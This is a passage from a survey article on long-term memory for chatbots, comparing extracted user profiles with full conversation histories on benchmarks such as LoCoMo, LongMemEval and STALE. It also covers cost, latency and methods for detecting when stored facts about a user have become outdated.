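| Letta | 18.1 | 24.6 | 69.7 | 16.0 | 32.3 |
| MemOS | 10.6 | 22.0 | 70.2 | 27.7 | 33.1 |
| Mirix | 55.4 | 35.4 | 68.9 | 13.0 | 41.3 |
| Memobase | 59.1 | 38.4 | 64.8 | 5.9 | 42.1 |
| Full history | 53.7 | 68.9 | 57.6 | 90.8 | 67.5 |
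| Correct evidence only | 94.9 | 99.5 | 79.5 | 27.3 | 75.3 |

Liu and colleagues attribute the gap between the full history and the memory systems to the systems, not to the language model's understanding of emotion. The updating scores support this, but all five systems beat the full history on questions, and two beat it on recording.

The scores for conflicts are hard to interpret. A model given exactly the right evidence scored 27.3, slightly less than one that had seen no earlier conversation. Excluding the conflict scores shrinks the full history's lead over Memobase from about 25 points to about 6. One of the paper's examples of a conflict is also debatable. A user with a known peanut allergy says they like peanuts, but someone can like a food that makes them ill.

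Human graders gave higher scores than GPT-4o mini did, especially on conflicts, where they scored the five systems between 40.8 and 46.9. Their overall scores ranged from 36.6 for Mem0 to 45.7 for Mirix. The scores therefore depend heavily on the grader, but the human graders also found that the systems missed a great deal.

### Finding the memory that would help

A well-written entry about a feeling or relationship is useful only if the system finds it at the right moment. Someone who feels lonely may talk about a disappointing evening without mentioning loneliness or any of the friends who could help, so similarity search has few words to match to the entry.

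Fu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ENPMR-Bench* with 1,872 short emotional-support dialogues in Chinese. They took four kinds of unmet need from Maslow's hierarchy, a psychological theory of human motivation, and worked with experts to decide which memories suit each need.

| Unmet need | Suitable memories |
|---|---|
| Physical comfort | Preferences, such as favourite foods |
| Love and belonging | Relationships |
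| Esteem | Achievements and relationships |
| Purpose | Goals, strengths and achievements |

The researchers wrote each dialogue around one stored memory and counted how often a search found it. The best search model ranked that memory first only 9.5% of the time and in the top ten 46.4% of the time.

A reply can be good even if it scores low for retrieval. In one example, a photographer feels misunderstood after visitors dismiss his environmental work. The intended memory is of a professor who admires his approach. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to reason step by step, it instead retrieved a memory of a little girl who left his exhibition wanting to use fewer plastic bags. Many people would find that comforting, though calling the professor might do more to help him feel less isolated.

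The quality of replies therefore differed less. GPT-4o rated DeepSeek-V3's replies 4.38 out of 5 for empathy with memories from the best ordinary search, 4.48 with MemOS, and 4.91 with the intended memory. The last condition has an advantage because the dialogue was built around that memory.

The models served the need for belonging worst. GPT-4o's replies scored 3.82 for empathy in dialogues about belonging and 4.56 in those about esteem, and the other three models showed the same pattern. They tended to recall an achievement when the user needed a relationship, which may be kind but doesn't address the user's loneliness.

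Fu and colleagues required the chatbot to use a memory in every reply. But in ordinary conversation, the best response to bad news is sometimes a simple question that doesn't refer to the past.

### Two weeks with a companion

Real users change what they want in ways a scripted dialogue can't anticipate. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) studied 19 adults who used a companion called PAIR over 14 days and 1,093 sessions. Claude Opus 4.8 interpreted their feelings and conducted the conversations. Each evening, GPT-5 mini wrote a memory note of up to 150 words about recurring concerns, corrections and the results of earlier advice.

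Participants rated their own feelings before seeing any interpretation from PAIR. Its estimates of how pleasant the feelings were correlated at 0.67 with these ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement, but its estimates of how calm or agitated people felt correlated at only 0.24. PAIR worked from text and discarded tone of voice when people spoke to it. Eight participants said it recognised the general feeling but misjudged its strength. One explained, "I'm just trying to vent. I'm not actually mad."

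This makes it risky to store an emotion's intensity, because a chatbot may record annoyance as rage and respond accordingly for weeks. A short quotation or the user's own rating would be safer. Precise estimates also seem to matter less than good questions. How well people felt understood was almost unrelated to the size of PAIR's errors, and many credited its follow-up questions.

Needs changed over the two weeks and from one conversation to the next. One man at first wanted empathy and later preferred practical suggestions. Another participant sometimes just wanted "something to listen to you" and found solutions overwhelming. PAIR based its approach mainly on how intense and controllable a situation seemed, and it moved towards advice within about ten turns. It could therefore identify the emotion correctly and still offer advice too soon.

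One woman received suggestions that she had "already tried" and that "had not worked". The evening note was supposed to include such outcomes, but at 150 words it had little room for two weeks of advice.

Twelve of the 19 participants said that PAIR had forgotten earlier context. One had discussed a presentation in the morning but found that PAIR didn't remember it at a later check-in. This may be because PAIR didn't summarise the day until after the evening session. Six participants said that it had taken their corrections into account, while nine said that corrections didn't last or that they had given up making them.

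People noticed when the memory worked. One participant, who usually went straight home after work and felt inactive there, began visiting a café instead, and PAIR later remembered the change and praised it. Average helpfulness ratings rose from 4.94 out of 7 in the first week to 5.14 in the second. The study had no comparison group without memory, so part of this rise may reflect people learning how to talk to PAIR.

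Quan and colleagues recommend asking whether someone wants to keep talking or get practical help, and letting the current answer override any stored preference. They also suggest recording whether the person followed each piece of advice and whether it helped. Someone who had no time for a walk may need a shorter one, while someone who took the walk and felt no better needs a different idea.

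## Summarised profile or full history: what the comparisons show

Suppose a user has had 200 sessions with a chatbot, averaging 600 tokens each. With the full history, the model reads 120,000 tokens before every reply, 240 times as many as with a 500-token profile. The product resends the history or profile with each message, so a new session of ten messages uses at least 1.2 million tokens with the full history and about 5,000 with the profile.

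Caching narrows the gap. When a prompt begins with exactly the same text as a recent one, the provider can reuse its earlier processing of that text and charge less for it. *Beyond the Context Window* (Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, 2026) gives the discount as 90% for both OpenAI's GPT-5 models and Anthropic's Claude. The 120,000 tokens then cost as much as 12,000 new ones, which is still 24 times the cost of the profile. The discount also depends on timing, so the company may pay full price both times if someone writes in the morning and again at night. Because the beginning of the prompt has to stay the same, a system that uses both transcripts and a frequently changing profile should put the profile last.

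Profiles also cost money to create, because a model has to write them. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit calculated the total cost for histories of about 101,600 tokens. GPT-5 nano extracted entries for a store built with Mem0, and GPT-5 mini answered the questions. The table shows this cost per user in US cents, with caching from the second question onwards.

| Questions asked | Mem0 store | Full history |
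|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| 20 | 7.0 | 9.5 |

The full history was cheaper until about the tenth question. If the cache had expired before every question, the store would have been cheaper from the second question on. With caching, the store saves about 2.5 cents per user after 20 questions, which matters mainly to a company with millions of users. The calculation leaves out the cost of updating the store as the user keeps talking.

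Users are more likely to notice the delay. *Convomem Benchmark* (Pakhomov, Nijkamp and Xiong, 2025), a Salesforce study, measured response times with up to 300 earlier conversations. Replies based on the full history took one or two seconds at first and 23 seconds at 300 conversations. Mem0 started at three to four seconds but never took more than about seven.

### An early experiment with dialogue

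If both methods produced equally good replies, speed and price would settle the choice between them. *Keep Me Updated! Memory Management in Long-term Conversations* (Bae et al., 2022) compared the replies by giving HyperCLOVA four different inputs and measuring its perplexity, for which lower is better, on 300 test sessions.

| Input | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 | Session 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
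| No memory | 4.02 | 4.79 | 4.07 | 4.22 |
| Full history | 4.06 | 4.49 | 4.65 | 4.67 |
| Profile, entries only added | 3.74 | 3.78 | 3.88 | 4.05 |
| Profile, entries updated | 3.74 | 3.77 | 3.79 | 3.94 |

By session 5, the model did worse with the full history than with no memory. Bae and colleagues suggest that the growing transcript contained too many distractions. The harm came from replies that didn't depend on the past. On the 22.4% of replies that annotators had marked as drawing on memory, the full history lowered perplexity from 6.66 to 4.25 in session 2 and from 7.11 to 6.62 in session 5, compared with no memory.

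This result is weak evidence about current models that can read 750,000 words. The sessions averaged 21 turns of about five Korean words each, so the "long" history that the tested model had trouble with was only around 400 words by session 5.

Bae and colleagues also had crowdworkers chat with the system in 775 live sessions and rate it after each one. The researchers adjusted the ratings for how generous each worker was, so that 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. On memory, the version that stored nothing scored −1.31, the version that only added entries scored 0.00, and the version that updated them scored 0.44. Coherence and consistency ratings did not differ significantly. None of the live versions used the full history, so these ratings support updating a profile but don't show that a profile is better than the full history.

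### LongMemEval and LoCoMo

The main argument for keeping the full history is that a chatbot can't use a summary to answer a question about something the summary left out. Research on how much this matters relies mainly on two tests.

Wu and colleagues built LongMemEval around 500 questions, each with its own history of sessions between a user and an assistant. The standard version has about 50 sessions and 115,000 tokens per question, and a longer one has 500 sessions and 1.5 million tokens. The invented user mentions the relevant facts in passing, for example by asking for help with insurance for a new car. The researchers hid these sessions among unrelated ones. Depending on the question, a system may have to find, combine, date or update facts about the user, recall what the assistant said, or make a personalised suggestion. Thirty questions have no answer in the history. GPT-4o grades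 the replies, and it agreed with human experts more than 97% of the time.

In 2024, both approaches did badly. GPT-4o answered 87.0% of the questions correctly when given only the relevant sessions, but 60.6% when given the whole history. On a much easier version of the test with three to six sessions, ChatGPT with GPT-4o, using its own memory, answered 57.7% of 97 questions correctly in August 2024, while the same model answered 91.8% when given the transcripts. Wu and colleagues found that ChatGPT tended to overwrite important information as the chats went on.

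The test has weaknesses. Only 30 of its questions concern preferences, and Pakhomov and colleagues calculate that a score on so few has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way. They also point out that some of the unrelated sessions come from other datasets. A system might therefore find the relevant sessions by their style.

LoCoMo's ten conversations are each between two invented people, not between a user and a chatbot. According to *RL-Guided Temporal Localization for Dual-Channel Retrieval in Long-Horizon Agent Memory* (2026), models generated the conversations from a personality and a timeline of events for each speaker, and human annotators checked them for consistency. *AMA* puts the average conversation at 27 sessions and 16,600 tokens, so a million-token window could hold about 60 of that length.

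Its 1,986 questions fall into five groups:

- 841 ask for one fact from one place.
- 282 combine facts from several places.
- 321 concern dates and order.
- 96 also need general knowledge.
- 446 have no answer in the conversation.

Many studies leave out the last group. Chhikara and colleagues, for example, excluded it, saying that it lacked reference answers. Most published scores therefore don't show whether a system makes things up when it has no information. Researchers used to grade answers by the words they shared with the reference, but a wrong answer can share most of its words with the right one, as "Alice is born in July" does with "Alice was born in March". Most researchers now use a language model to grade the answers.

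### Mem0 against the full history

Chhikara and colleagues used LoCoMo in 2025 to compare their own system, Mem0, with the full history and other methods. Mem0 ran on GPT-4o mini, which also answered the questions. Each score is the percentage of answers that a model judge accepted.

| Method | Score | Tokens read | Typical delay | 95% of replies within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 72.9 | 26,031 | 9.9 s | 17.1 s |
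| Mem0 with a graph | 68.4 | 3,616 | 1.1 s | 2.6 s |
| Mem0 | 66.9 | 1,764 | 0.7 s | 1.4 s |
| Best ordinary retrieval | 61.0 | about 512 | 0.8 s | 1.9 s |
| ChatGPT's saved memories | 52.9 | 4,437 | 0.5 s | 0.9 s |

Mem0 kept 92% of the full history's accuracy while reading 7% as many tokens. For a product that has to answer quickly, this looks like a good bargain. ChatGPT's memories did particularly badly on questions about time, at 21.7, because most of them had no date even though the researchers had asked for one. (ChatGPT's delay is also flattering, since it doesn't include any search.)

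*MemMachine* (2026) argues that memory systems do better than the full history on LoCoMo even when the conversation fits into the context window, because models overlook what is in the middle. In the figures from Chhikara and colleagues, however, the full history does better than Mem0, and its lead is much larger with newer models. In March 2026, Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit published the following percentages of correct answers.

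| Test | Mem0 store, GPT-5 mini | Full history, GPT-5 mini | Full history, GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 57.7 | 92.9 | 81.7 |
| LongMemEval | 49.0 | 82.4 | 48.2 |
| PersonaMem v2 | 62.5 | 69.8 | 60.5 |

On LoCoMo, the full history led by 6 points in Chhikara and colleagues' test and by 35 points here. The two results aren't directly comparable, because this time the small GPT-5 nano wrote the entries and a different model graded the answers. Still, a better answering model can make more use of a complete history, and it can't recover what an entry omits. The full history's lead depends heavily on the answering model. GPT-OSS-120B, given 100,000 tokens of history, did no better than the Mem0 store.

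One LongMemEval question asks how many days passed between a visit to the Museum of Modern Art and an exhibition at the Metropolitan Museum. Mem0 had stored "Interested in art-themed day trips" without the dates, and the model using Mem0 answered 0 days. The model that read the transcripts gave the correct answer, 7.

### Whether the summary or the search loses the detail

Mem0 differs from the full history in two ways. It stores extracted entries instead of the conversation, and it gives the model only some of them. *Fidelity Before Structure* (An, 2026) separated these differences by changing only what the system stored and keeping the search method, answering model and judge the same. GPT-4o answered 699 LoCoMo questions, a set that excluded unanswerable questions and those that ask for one fact from one place.

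| What GPT-4o read | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 59.9% |
| Original passages found by a search | 43.9% |
| Original passages and extracted entries found by a search | 42.5% |
| Extracted entries found by a search | 28.0% |

Searching lowered the score by 16 points, and replacing the original words with entries lowered it by another 16. On LongMemEval, where histories are several times longer, original passages scored 67.4% and extracted entries 45.4%. The passages also scored higher than the 60.6% GPT-4o got when given the whole history, although a different judge graded that result. For GPT-4o, searching seems to hurt at 20,000 tokens but help at 115,000.

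An gives an example of how rewording loses information. A programmer says "Please use type hints everywhere" (type hints are labels in code that show what kind of data it expects). The summary "the user prefers type hints" leaves out the instruction to include them in every function.

Extracted entries worked much better than original passages on artificial conversations in which each important fact was one clear statement. When a question required combining two or three of these facts, the model passed 81% of the time with entries and about 25% with original passages. People rarely state facts this clearly, but some uses come close, such as a project assistant that records decisions and deadlines. On the ordinary tests, the model given original passages was also worse at recognising that a question had no answer.

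Better entries can close much of the gap. In *When Does Selection Replace Extraction?* (September 2026), Sharma and Lall compared original messages with entries from engram, their own extraction system, which dates facts and marks replaced ones as ended. They published their plan before running the test, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards. GPT-4o mini answered 778 LoCoMo questions after reading either three entries or a similar amount of original text, selected by a second model. Under human grading, answers based on the entries scored only about 2 points higher. When the model could read more, extraction systems were more accurate. But storing original messages was over 3,000 times cheaper because no language model had to process them first.

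The result also depends on how much text the model can read. Sharma and Lall describe an experiment by Kang et al. (2026) in which condensed notes scored up to 48 points higher than the original records when only 32 tokens were available. Once the relevant records fitted, keeping them unchanged worked better. A profile therefore makes most sense when space is very short, which is rare with today's context windows.

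### When nobody asks a test question

LongMemEval and LoCoMo test memory with direct questions about past conversations. Real users seldom ask such questions, and instead mention something they have discussed before and expect the chatbot to remember it.

*MemUse* (Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara, 2026) compares summaries with fuller histories, using data from 40 people who kept a diary with a chatbot called Luke from November 2025 to February 2026. Luke ran on GPT-4.1 mini and received a summary of up to 150 words in each of the 1,872 sessions. Each time, the system randomly chose whether to add nothing, the most important 10% or 50% of the earlier messages, all of them, or ten messages retrieved from one of these three sets.

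The researchers later found 72 moments when a user had referred to an earlier conversation or tested Luke's memory. They checked whether a natural reply showed any memory of the subject, and separately asked the model direct questions about the same facts. The table also shows scores on LoCoMo and two similar tests, and how far users' satisfaction was from their own average, in standard deviations.

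| Given to the model | Existing tests | Direct questions about the 72 moments | Natural replies showing memory | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary only | 19.7% | 44.9% | 23.6% | +0.02 |
| Summary and half the messages | 65.9% | 72.4% | 25.0% | +0.02 |
| Summary and all messages | 70.1% | 78.8% | 22.2% | −0.04 |
| Summary and retrieval from all messages | 63.7% | 62.2% | 26.4% | −0.02 |

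With all the messages rather than the summary alone, the model could answer far more questions, but it didn't seem to remember more in conversation and users were no happier. It also processed 22 times as many tokens, and the average delay rose from 1.9 to 3.3 seconds.

In one case, a user said she would relax with the music Luke had recommended. The model had been given every earlier message, but it wished her a peaceful moment and named no music. When asked directly, it listed Ryuichi Sakamoto and three other Japanese musicians.

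Sumida and colleagues emphasise that only 7.9% of the facts behind these moments appeared in the natural replies, while 78.8% of answers to direct questions were correct. This comparison is rather harsh, because Luke's instructions asked for one or two sentences, and a friend who remembered all four musicians would probably mention only one. The share of replies that showed any memory is a fairer measure, but it was also low.

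Newer models did better on this measure, but more history still made little difference. GPT-5.5 showed memory in 53.4% of its replies with only the summary and 52.1% with all messages. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 32.9% and 37.0%. GPT-4.1 mini improved much more with Mem0, reaching 58.3%, but it then answered only 41.5% of the direct questions. Perhaps it is easier for a model to work a few relevant notes into a reply than to pick something out of months of transcripts.

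These results suggest that transcripts added little for people who were writing about their day. They don't mean that people are indifferent to memory, because every version had a summary. Users openly referred to earlier conversations, or Luke brought up the past itself, in only about 3.5% of sessions. When users did refer to the past, their satisfaction was about half a standard deviation higher when the reply showed memory, but this rests on 48 sessions from 16 people. Someone who uses a chatbot to manage a legal dispute would probably care more about exact recall.

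### Keeping both

A hybrid keeps a profile for everyday use and the transcripts for details. It could work like this:

1. The chatbot reads the profile with every message.
2. When a message depends on a detail, the software searches the transcripts and adds the best passages with their dates.
3. The model answers from both, and if they disagree it can use the dates to find the latest statement.

With a 500-token profile and five 300-token passages from the transcript, the model reads 2,000 tokens instead of the 120,000 in the full history. It can find the user's diet in the profile and the name of a restaurant in the passages.

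The entries can also help the search. Wu and colleagues stored each exchange in its original wording but added the facts extracted from it to the index. A search for "car" can then find the conversation about insurance, because one of the extracted facts is that the user bought a car. As a result, the share of relevant exchanges found rose by 9.4% and the accuracy of answers rose by 5.4%. Reflective Memory Management similarly links each topic summary to the turns behind it.

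Simply storing entries and passages together doesn't guarantee an improvement. In An's test, the mixed store scored 42.5% and original passages alone 43.9%, so adding the entries did no clear harm but didn't help. *LeanMem* (2026) treats different kinds of information differently. It keeps condensed memories of events, revises some of them, and fetches evidence from the raw history when a question requires it. With GPT-4.1 mini, its accuracy was 15.1 percentage points higher on LongMemEval than that of the best other memory system compared, and 5.5 points higher on LoCoMo.

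Pakhomov and colleagues tried a hybrid that writes no entries in advance. When a question arrives, the system divides the history into blocks of ten conversations. A model extracts relevant notes from each block, and another call answers from the notes. With 300 conversations, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 70.8% with this method on questions that depended on one earlier remark, compared with 63.5% when it read everything at once. On questions that depended on two remarks, it scored 57.7% with the hybrid and 65.5% when it read everything at once. A model that reads only one block can miss a remark that seems harmless by itself but becomes important in combination with something in another block. The hybrid is faster because the blocks can be processed at the same time, but the system still has to read the whole history for every question.

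A product can also change methods as the history grows. Pakhomov and colleagues recommend using the full history for the first 30 conversations and consider it workable up to about 150. They estimate that an hour of chat a day produces only 100,000 tokens in four weeks. There may therefore be little reason to have a model filter a new user's history.

### Exact details, current facts and patterns

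The original words are usually best for recalling an exact detail, and their advantage grows with the number of details needed. In one of Pakhomov and colleagues' examples, a user buys 50 shares, later buys 30 more, then sells 20 and asks how many are left. The answer is wrong if any of the three transactions is missing. With 300 conversations, the full history gave about 84% correct answers on questions that depended on one fact and 83% on those that depended on six, while Mem0's accuracy fell from 61% to 25%.

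A profile is better suited to current facts, such as where someone lives, because a good update rule leaves only one address. But this works only if the system detects the change. In one LongMemEval history, a user goes to yoga twice a week and later mentions going three times. Mem0 still had the old figure, while GPT-5 mini found the new one in the transcripts. When users state a change openly, models now seem to follow it well even in long histories. In Pakhomov and colleagues' test, models given the full history answered 96–98% of questions about such changes correctly at first and 85–92% after 300 conversations. In STALE, a test of changes that users never announce, memory systems often do no better than plain models.

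Current facts also matter when the user's question doesn't mention them. A user who broke an ankle last week may ask what to do at the weekend. A search for "weekend" may not retrieve the injury, but a profile that the model reads every time can include the fact that she is in a cast until March. Mem0, which retrieves selected entries, scored 25–45% on questions of this kind, against 63–82% for the full history. A short profile that the model always reads in full might do better than Mem0, but Pakhomov and colleagues didn't test one.

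The evidence on patterns over time is mixed. Wu and colleagues found that storing only extracted facts lowered accuracy overall but raised it on questions that combine several sessions. In *Locomo-Plus* (2026), models still recalled simple facts as conversations grew longer, but they struggled more with facts spread over time, and their ability to respect constraints that the speaker had only implied fell sharply. In ES-MemEval, retrieving a few whole sessions helped only slightly with describing the user.

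Results differ on how closely a profile matches the full history for stable preferences, which should be the easiest pattern for it to capture. On PersonaMem v2, which tests knowledge of a user's traits and habits, the Mem0 store came within about 7 points of the full history. Pakhomov and colleagues found a far larger gap for preferences, with Mem0 scoring 30–45% and the full history 77–90%. The two studies used different models and questions, so it is hard to say which result is more typical.

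If a user asks, "Do I sleep worse when I travel?", a search of past chats may return three bad nights in hotels and none of the good ones. A profile entry such as "sleeps badly when travelling" answers the question immediately, but it may rest on the same three nights. To check the entry, a model would have to go through every trip in the transcripts, and even the full transcripts contain only the nights the user thought worth mentioning.

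## Changes the user never announces

A user tells a chatbot that she enjoys cycling to work every day and asks it to recommend some gear. Months later she writes, "I broke my leg while playing basketball yesterday", and asks how to recover. Most people would realize at once that she can't cycle for now. But the second message doesn't mention cycling, so an update rule that looks for explicit contradictions may find none, and the chatbot could suggest a bike route the following week.

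*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to define an *implicit conflict*, which occurs when new information, together with common knowledge about the world, makes an earlier belief about the user false without anyone saying so. A message such as "I no longer cycle to work" would make the conflict explicit.

### The same attribute or a knock-on effect

Sometimes a user's earlier and later statements concern the same attribute. For example, a user says that he lives in Seattle and later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. A system that files both statements under "home" has a good chance of detecting the conflict.

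In the cycling example, a change in one attribute (health) also changes another (commuting), which Chao and colleagues call a propagated conflict. It is harder to detect because the system has to infer that a broken leg rules out cycling, which the user has no reason to explain.

The boundary between the two types can be unclear. In another of the paper's examples, a user who has got used to the pace of life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot, driven indoors by dry heat. The paper treats this as a change of climate that spreads to the user's location. But the climate didn't make the user move, and the scorpion is only a clue to where they are now, which might be on holiday.

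Some of these profile entries may also be only temporarily false. A broken leg interrupts a cycling habit but doesn't necessarily end it, so an entry that lists the user as a cyclist may be true again by spring.

### How STALE works

The STALE test contains 400 scenarios, half of each type. Its builders made them in four steps:

1. Qwen3.5-Plus invented a person and wrote a statement that established one fact about them, based on a list of 104 attributes such as commuting, debt and sleep disorders.
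2. GPT-5.2 wrote a later statement that made the fact untrue without mentioning it, and checked that the pair was plausible.
3. Members of the research team reviewed and edited the results.
4. Models expanded each statement into a short chat, and the researchers placed the two chats among 48 unrelated sessions, for a total of about 150,000 tokens.

Each scenario comes with three separate queries, or 1,200 in all.

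| Probe | Example | What a good answer does |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Does the user still commute by bike? | Recognises that this has probably changed |
| False assumption | Since the user enjoys cycling to work, which scenic route could they try tomorrow? | Questions the assumption or allows for the injury |
| Dependent task | I have to be at the office tomorrow. What's the best way to get there? | Suggests something possible with a broken leg |

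Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite graded the answers. Its grades matched human grades on 95.8% of a sample of 240 answers, and most of its errors came from grading too strictly. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the systems tested.

| Change and probe | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o mini | LightMem | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same attribute: direct question | 92.0 | 76.0 | 35.0 | 30.0 | 52.5 | 17.0 |
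| Same attribute: false assumption | 30.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Same attribute: dependent task | 71.0 | 39.0 | 29.0 | 11.0 | 23.5 | 22.0 |
| Knock-on effect: direct question | 69.0 | 42.0 | 9.0 | 9.5 | 21.5 | 3.5 |
| Knock-on effect: false assumption | 14.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Knock-on effect: dependent task | 55.0 | 23.0 | 17.0 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| Overall | 55.2 | 31.3 | 15.7 | 8.7 | 17.8 | 8.3 |

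Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the plain models, although it had also written the probe questions. It was right 92% of the time when asked directly about changes to a single attribute, but only 30% of the time when the question assumed the old fact, which it often accepted.

The memory systems LightMem and Mem0 both ran on GPT-4o mini. LightMem scored twice as high as GPT-4o mini without a memory system, while Mem0 and three other memory systems scored slightly lower than the model alone. The model alone had an easier task because the researchers had removed some unrelated sessions to fit its context window.

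The false-assumption scores may overstate the risk in ordinary conversations, because the test questions refer to "the user", as if someone else were asking. A user who says "since I cycle to work" is giving new evidence about herself, and the most sensible conclusion may be that her injured leg has healed. The more realistic risk is that the false assumption comes from the chatbot's own profile.

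STALE also has no questions about facts that have stayed the same, so a system that treated every stored fact as possibly out of date would do very well on the direct questions.

### Results with other models

*TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) adapted the knock-on scenarios for teams of AI agents. One agent leaves, four others change the shared information, and the first returns with its old notes. Under a baseline called Static, Gemini 3 Flash scored 70.3% across the three probes, Qwen3.5-122B 28.3% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 22.1%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had averaged 46.0% on the original knock-on scenarios, but the change of format makes the figures hard to compare.

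TRACE adds a check when the agent returns. A model first lists events that might undermine each old note, and a second step then determines whether they do. This raised the scores to 88.8%, 52.3% and 54.4%. Neither study includes the strongest models of late 2026, so current products may do better.

### Finding new information without using it

LightMem retrieves up to 20 entries for each question. To find where it fails, Chao and colleagues checked whether these entries included the evidence of the change.

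| | Direct question | False assumption | Dependent task |
|---|---|---|---|
| New evidence retrieved | 77.5% | 77.5% | 67.8% |
| Old evidence ranked first | 88.2% | 84.5% | 25.5% |
| Wrong answer despite new evidence | 56.1% | 99.0% | 78.6% |

The search usually found the new evidence, but when the question mentioned the old fact, the old entry nearly always ranked higher, presumably because it was more similar to the question. *MemConflict*, a May 2026 test of six memory systems, also distinguishes finding the right entry from ranking it highly, and found that no system did best on every kind of conflict.

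The problem began earlier, when LightMem saved the new information and looked up the three most similar old entries. These included the newly outdated entry in 60.5% of cases, but LightMem marked it for updating in only 3.3% of those cases, or about 2% of all cases.

In one scenario, a user moved from Seattle to Austin. When asked directly, the chatbot correctly answered that the user had moved. But when asked for resources in the user's Seattle neighbourhood, it gave advice about Seattle. In the memory search for that request, the old Seattle entry ranked first and the best entry about Austin ranked tenth.

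LightMem sometimes answered correctly even when the old entry came first. One user had kept two evenings a week free for friends, then started night shifts that left only one evening free. When the user asked about joining a class every Tuesday and Thursday evening, the chatbot advised against it.

Plain models can also fail when given all the evidence. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash the relevant sessions for 306 LongMemEval questions. The model got 36 wrong. Model judges attributed 16 of these errors to an old or incomplete version of a fact, though human graders did so less often. Letting the model reason before answering didn't help in a smaller test of 50 questions.

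One possible reason is that models do little to reconcile the two sessions as they read. Chao and colleagues measured attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each part of its input, in two Qwen3.5 models. The models drew on both sessions when processing the final question, but very little on the old session when processing the new one. Attention is only indirect evidence of how a model reaches an answer, but this result fits the idea that models don't examine the conflict until someone asks a question, and that the question's wording can then favour the old fact.

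### CUPMEM, step by step

Chao and colleagues built a system called CUPMEM that tries to settle such conflicts when new information arrives. For the user with the broken leg, it would work roughly like this:

1. After the session, a model picks out statements about the user's current situation and files each in one of 33 slots, such as "current health state" or "current commute mode". The broken leg goes under health.
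2. The system compares the new statement with old entries in the same slot. It can add the statement, refine or replace an old entry, or leave things as they are.
3. It then searches for old entries elsewhere that the news may affect. A model predicts which other parts of life depend on the change, here routine and transport, and a broader search adds a few more candidates.
4. A model decides whether to keep each of these entries, retire it as stale, replace it or mark the current state as unknown. "Unknown" suits "cycles to work", because the user hasn't said how she travels now.
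5. When a question arrives, the system checks what it assumes. The chatbot answers only from active entries and treats retired ones as history.

With GPT-4o mini, CUPMEM scored 68.0% overall, against 8.7% for the same model without it. The biggest improvement was on false assumptions, where it scored 78% for changes to the same attribute and 75% for knock-on effects. On dependent tasks, which most resemble ordinary use, it scored only 32% and 43%, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro without any memory system. These tasks require the model to act on a change as well as know about it, for example by planning a journey for a user who can't cycle.

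CUPMEM's builders also built the test. They say they designed the slots independently of the test's list of attributes, but the two are similar. For example, the list includes "commute modality" and "climate and weather", and the slots include "current commute mode" and "current weather pattern".

Xiong and colleagues had mixed results when they ran the method with Qwen3.5-122B on 60 of their adapted knock-on scenarios. It scored 80.6% overall and 75.0% on dependent tasks, which suggests that the weak original result was partly due to GPT-4o mini. But it used about two million tokens per scenario, four times as many as TRACE and nine times as many as the simpler methods.

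CUPMEM did much worse on medical records. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (Haghifam, Rajabi and colleagues, 2026) compared eight memory systems, including its own, on four sets of clinical questions, each with two answering models. CUPMEM came last in seven of the eight comparisons. Its slots cover everyday life and have no obvious place for a series of blood tests or drug doses, so the poor results are probably due more to the fixed slots than to the idea of checking old entries.

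### Changes that spread through several steps

A change can also invalidate conclusions and plans based on the old fact. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who is free on Friday afternoon. The assistant concludes that a review at three o'clock is possible and plans to schedule it. The user then mentions a flight that afternoon. This contradicts the first fact, but the conclusion and the plan stay in memory unless the system keeps track of what they were based on.

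Their system, StateGraph, records these dependencies. Before accepting one, it asks a model whether the conclusion would still hold if the earlier fact were no longer true. There are three main outcomes when that fact later fails:

- If the conclusion depended on it and nothing else supports it, the system retires the conclusion.
- If the fact was only part of the support, the system marks the conclusion as uncertain, and the chatbot should ask before relying on it.
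- If there is another good reason to believe the conclusion, it stays.

These distinctions keep a single piece of news from removing many entries that are still correct. When the researchers instead retired everything connected to a changed fact, the rate of wrongly retired entries rose from 5.2% to 25.0%.

The researchers tested StateGraph on 50 scenarios, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the model. For effects one step away, StateGraph's F1 score for finding what had changed was 82.7, compared with 75.8 for their own version of CUPMEM. For effects three or more steps away, StateGraph scored 75.1 and CUPMEM scored 49.1. Their version of CUPMEM missed 29.6% of the necessary changes and had a wrongful-retirement rate of 10.6%, so excessive doubt doesn't seem to be its main weakness.

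However, the researchers wrote the scenarios themselves, and only ten involved three or more steps. On STALE, StateGraph and CUPMEM scored almost the same, at 52.0% and 51.7%.

### Preferences that drift

Each STALE scenario has one change, but tastes may change repeatedly and gradually. *From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, Findings of ACL, 2026) introduces Memora, a test that follows ten invented professionals for periods of a week, a month and three months. The longest histories average 1,991 sessions. In one example, a user loves Christopher Nolan's films, gets bored with them and starts to enjoy comedies.

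Most tests give full marks to an answer that contains the right information, even if it also contains something outdated. Memora subtracts a penalty:

score = max(0, A − w(1 − B))

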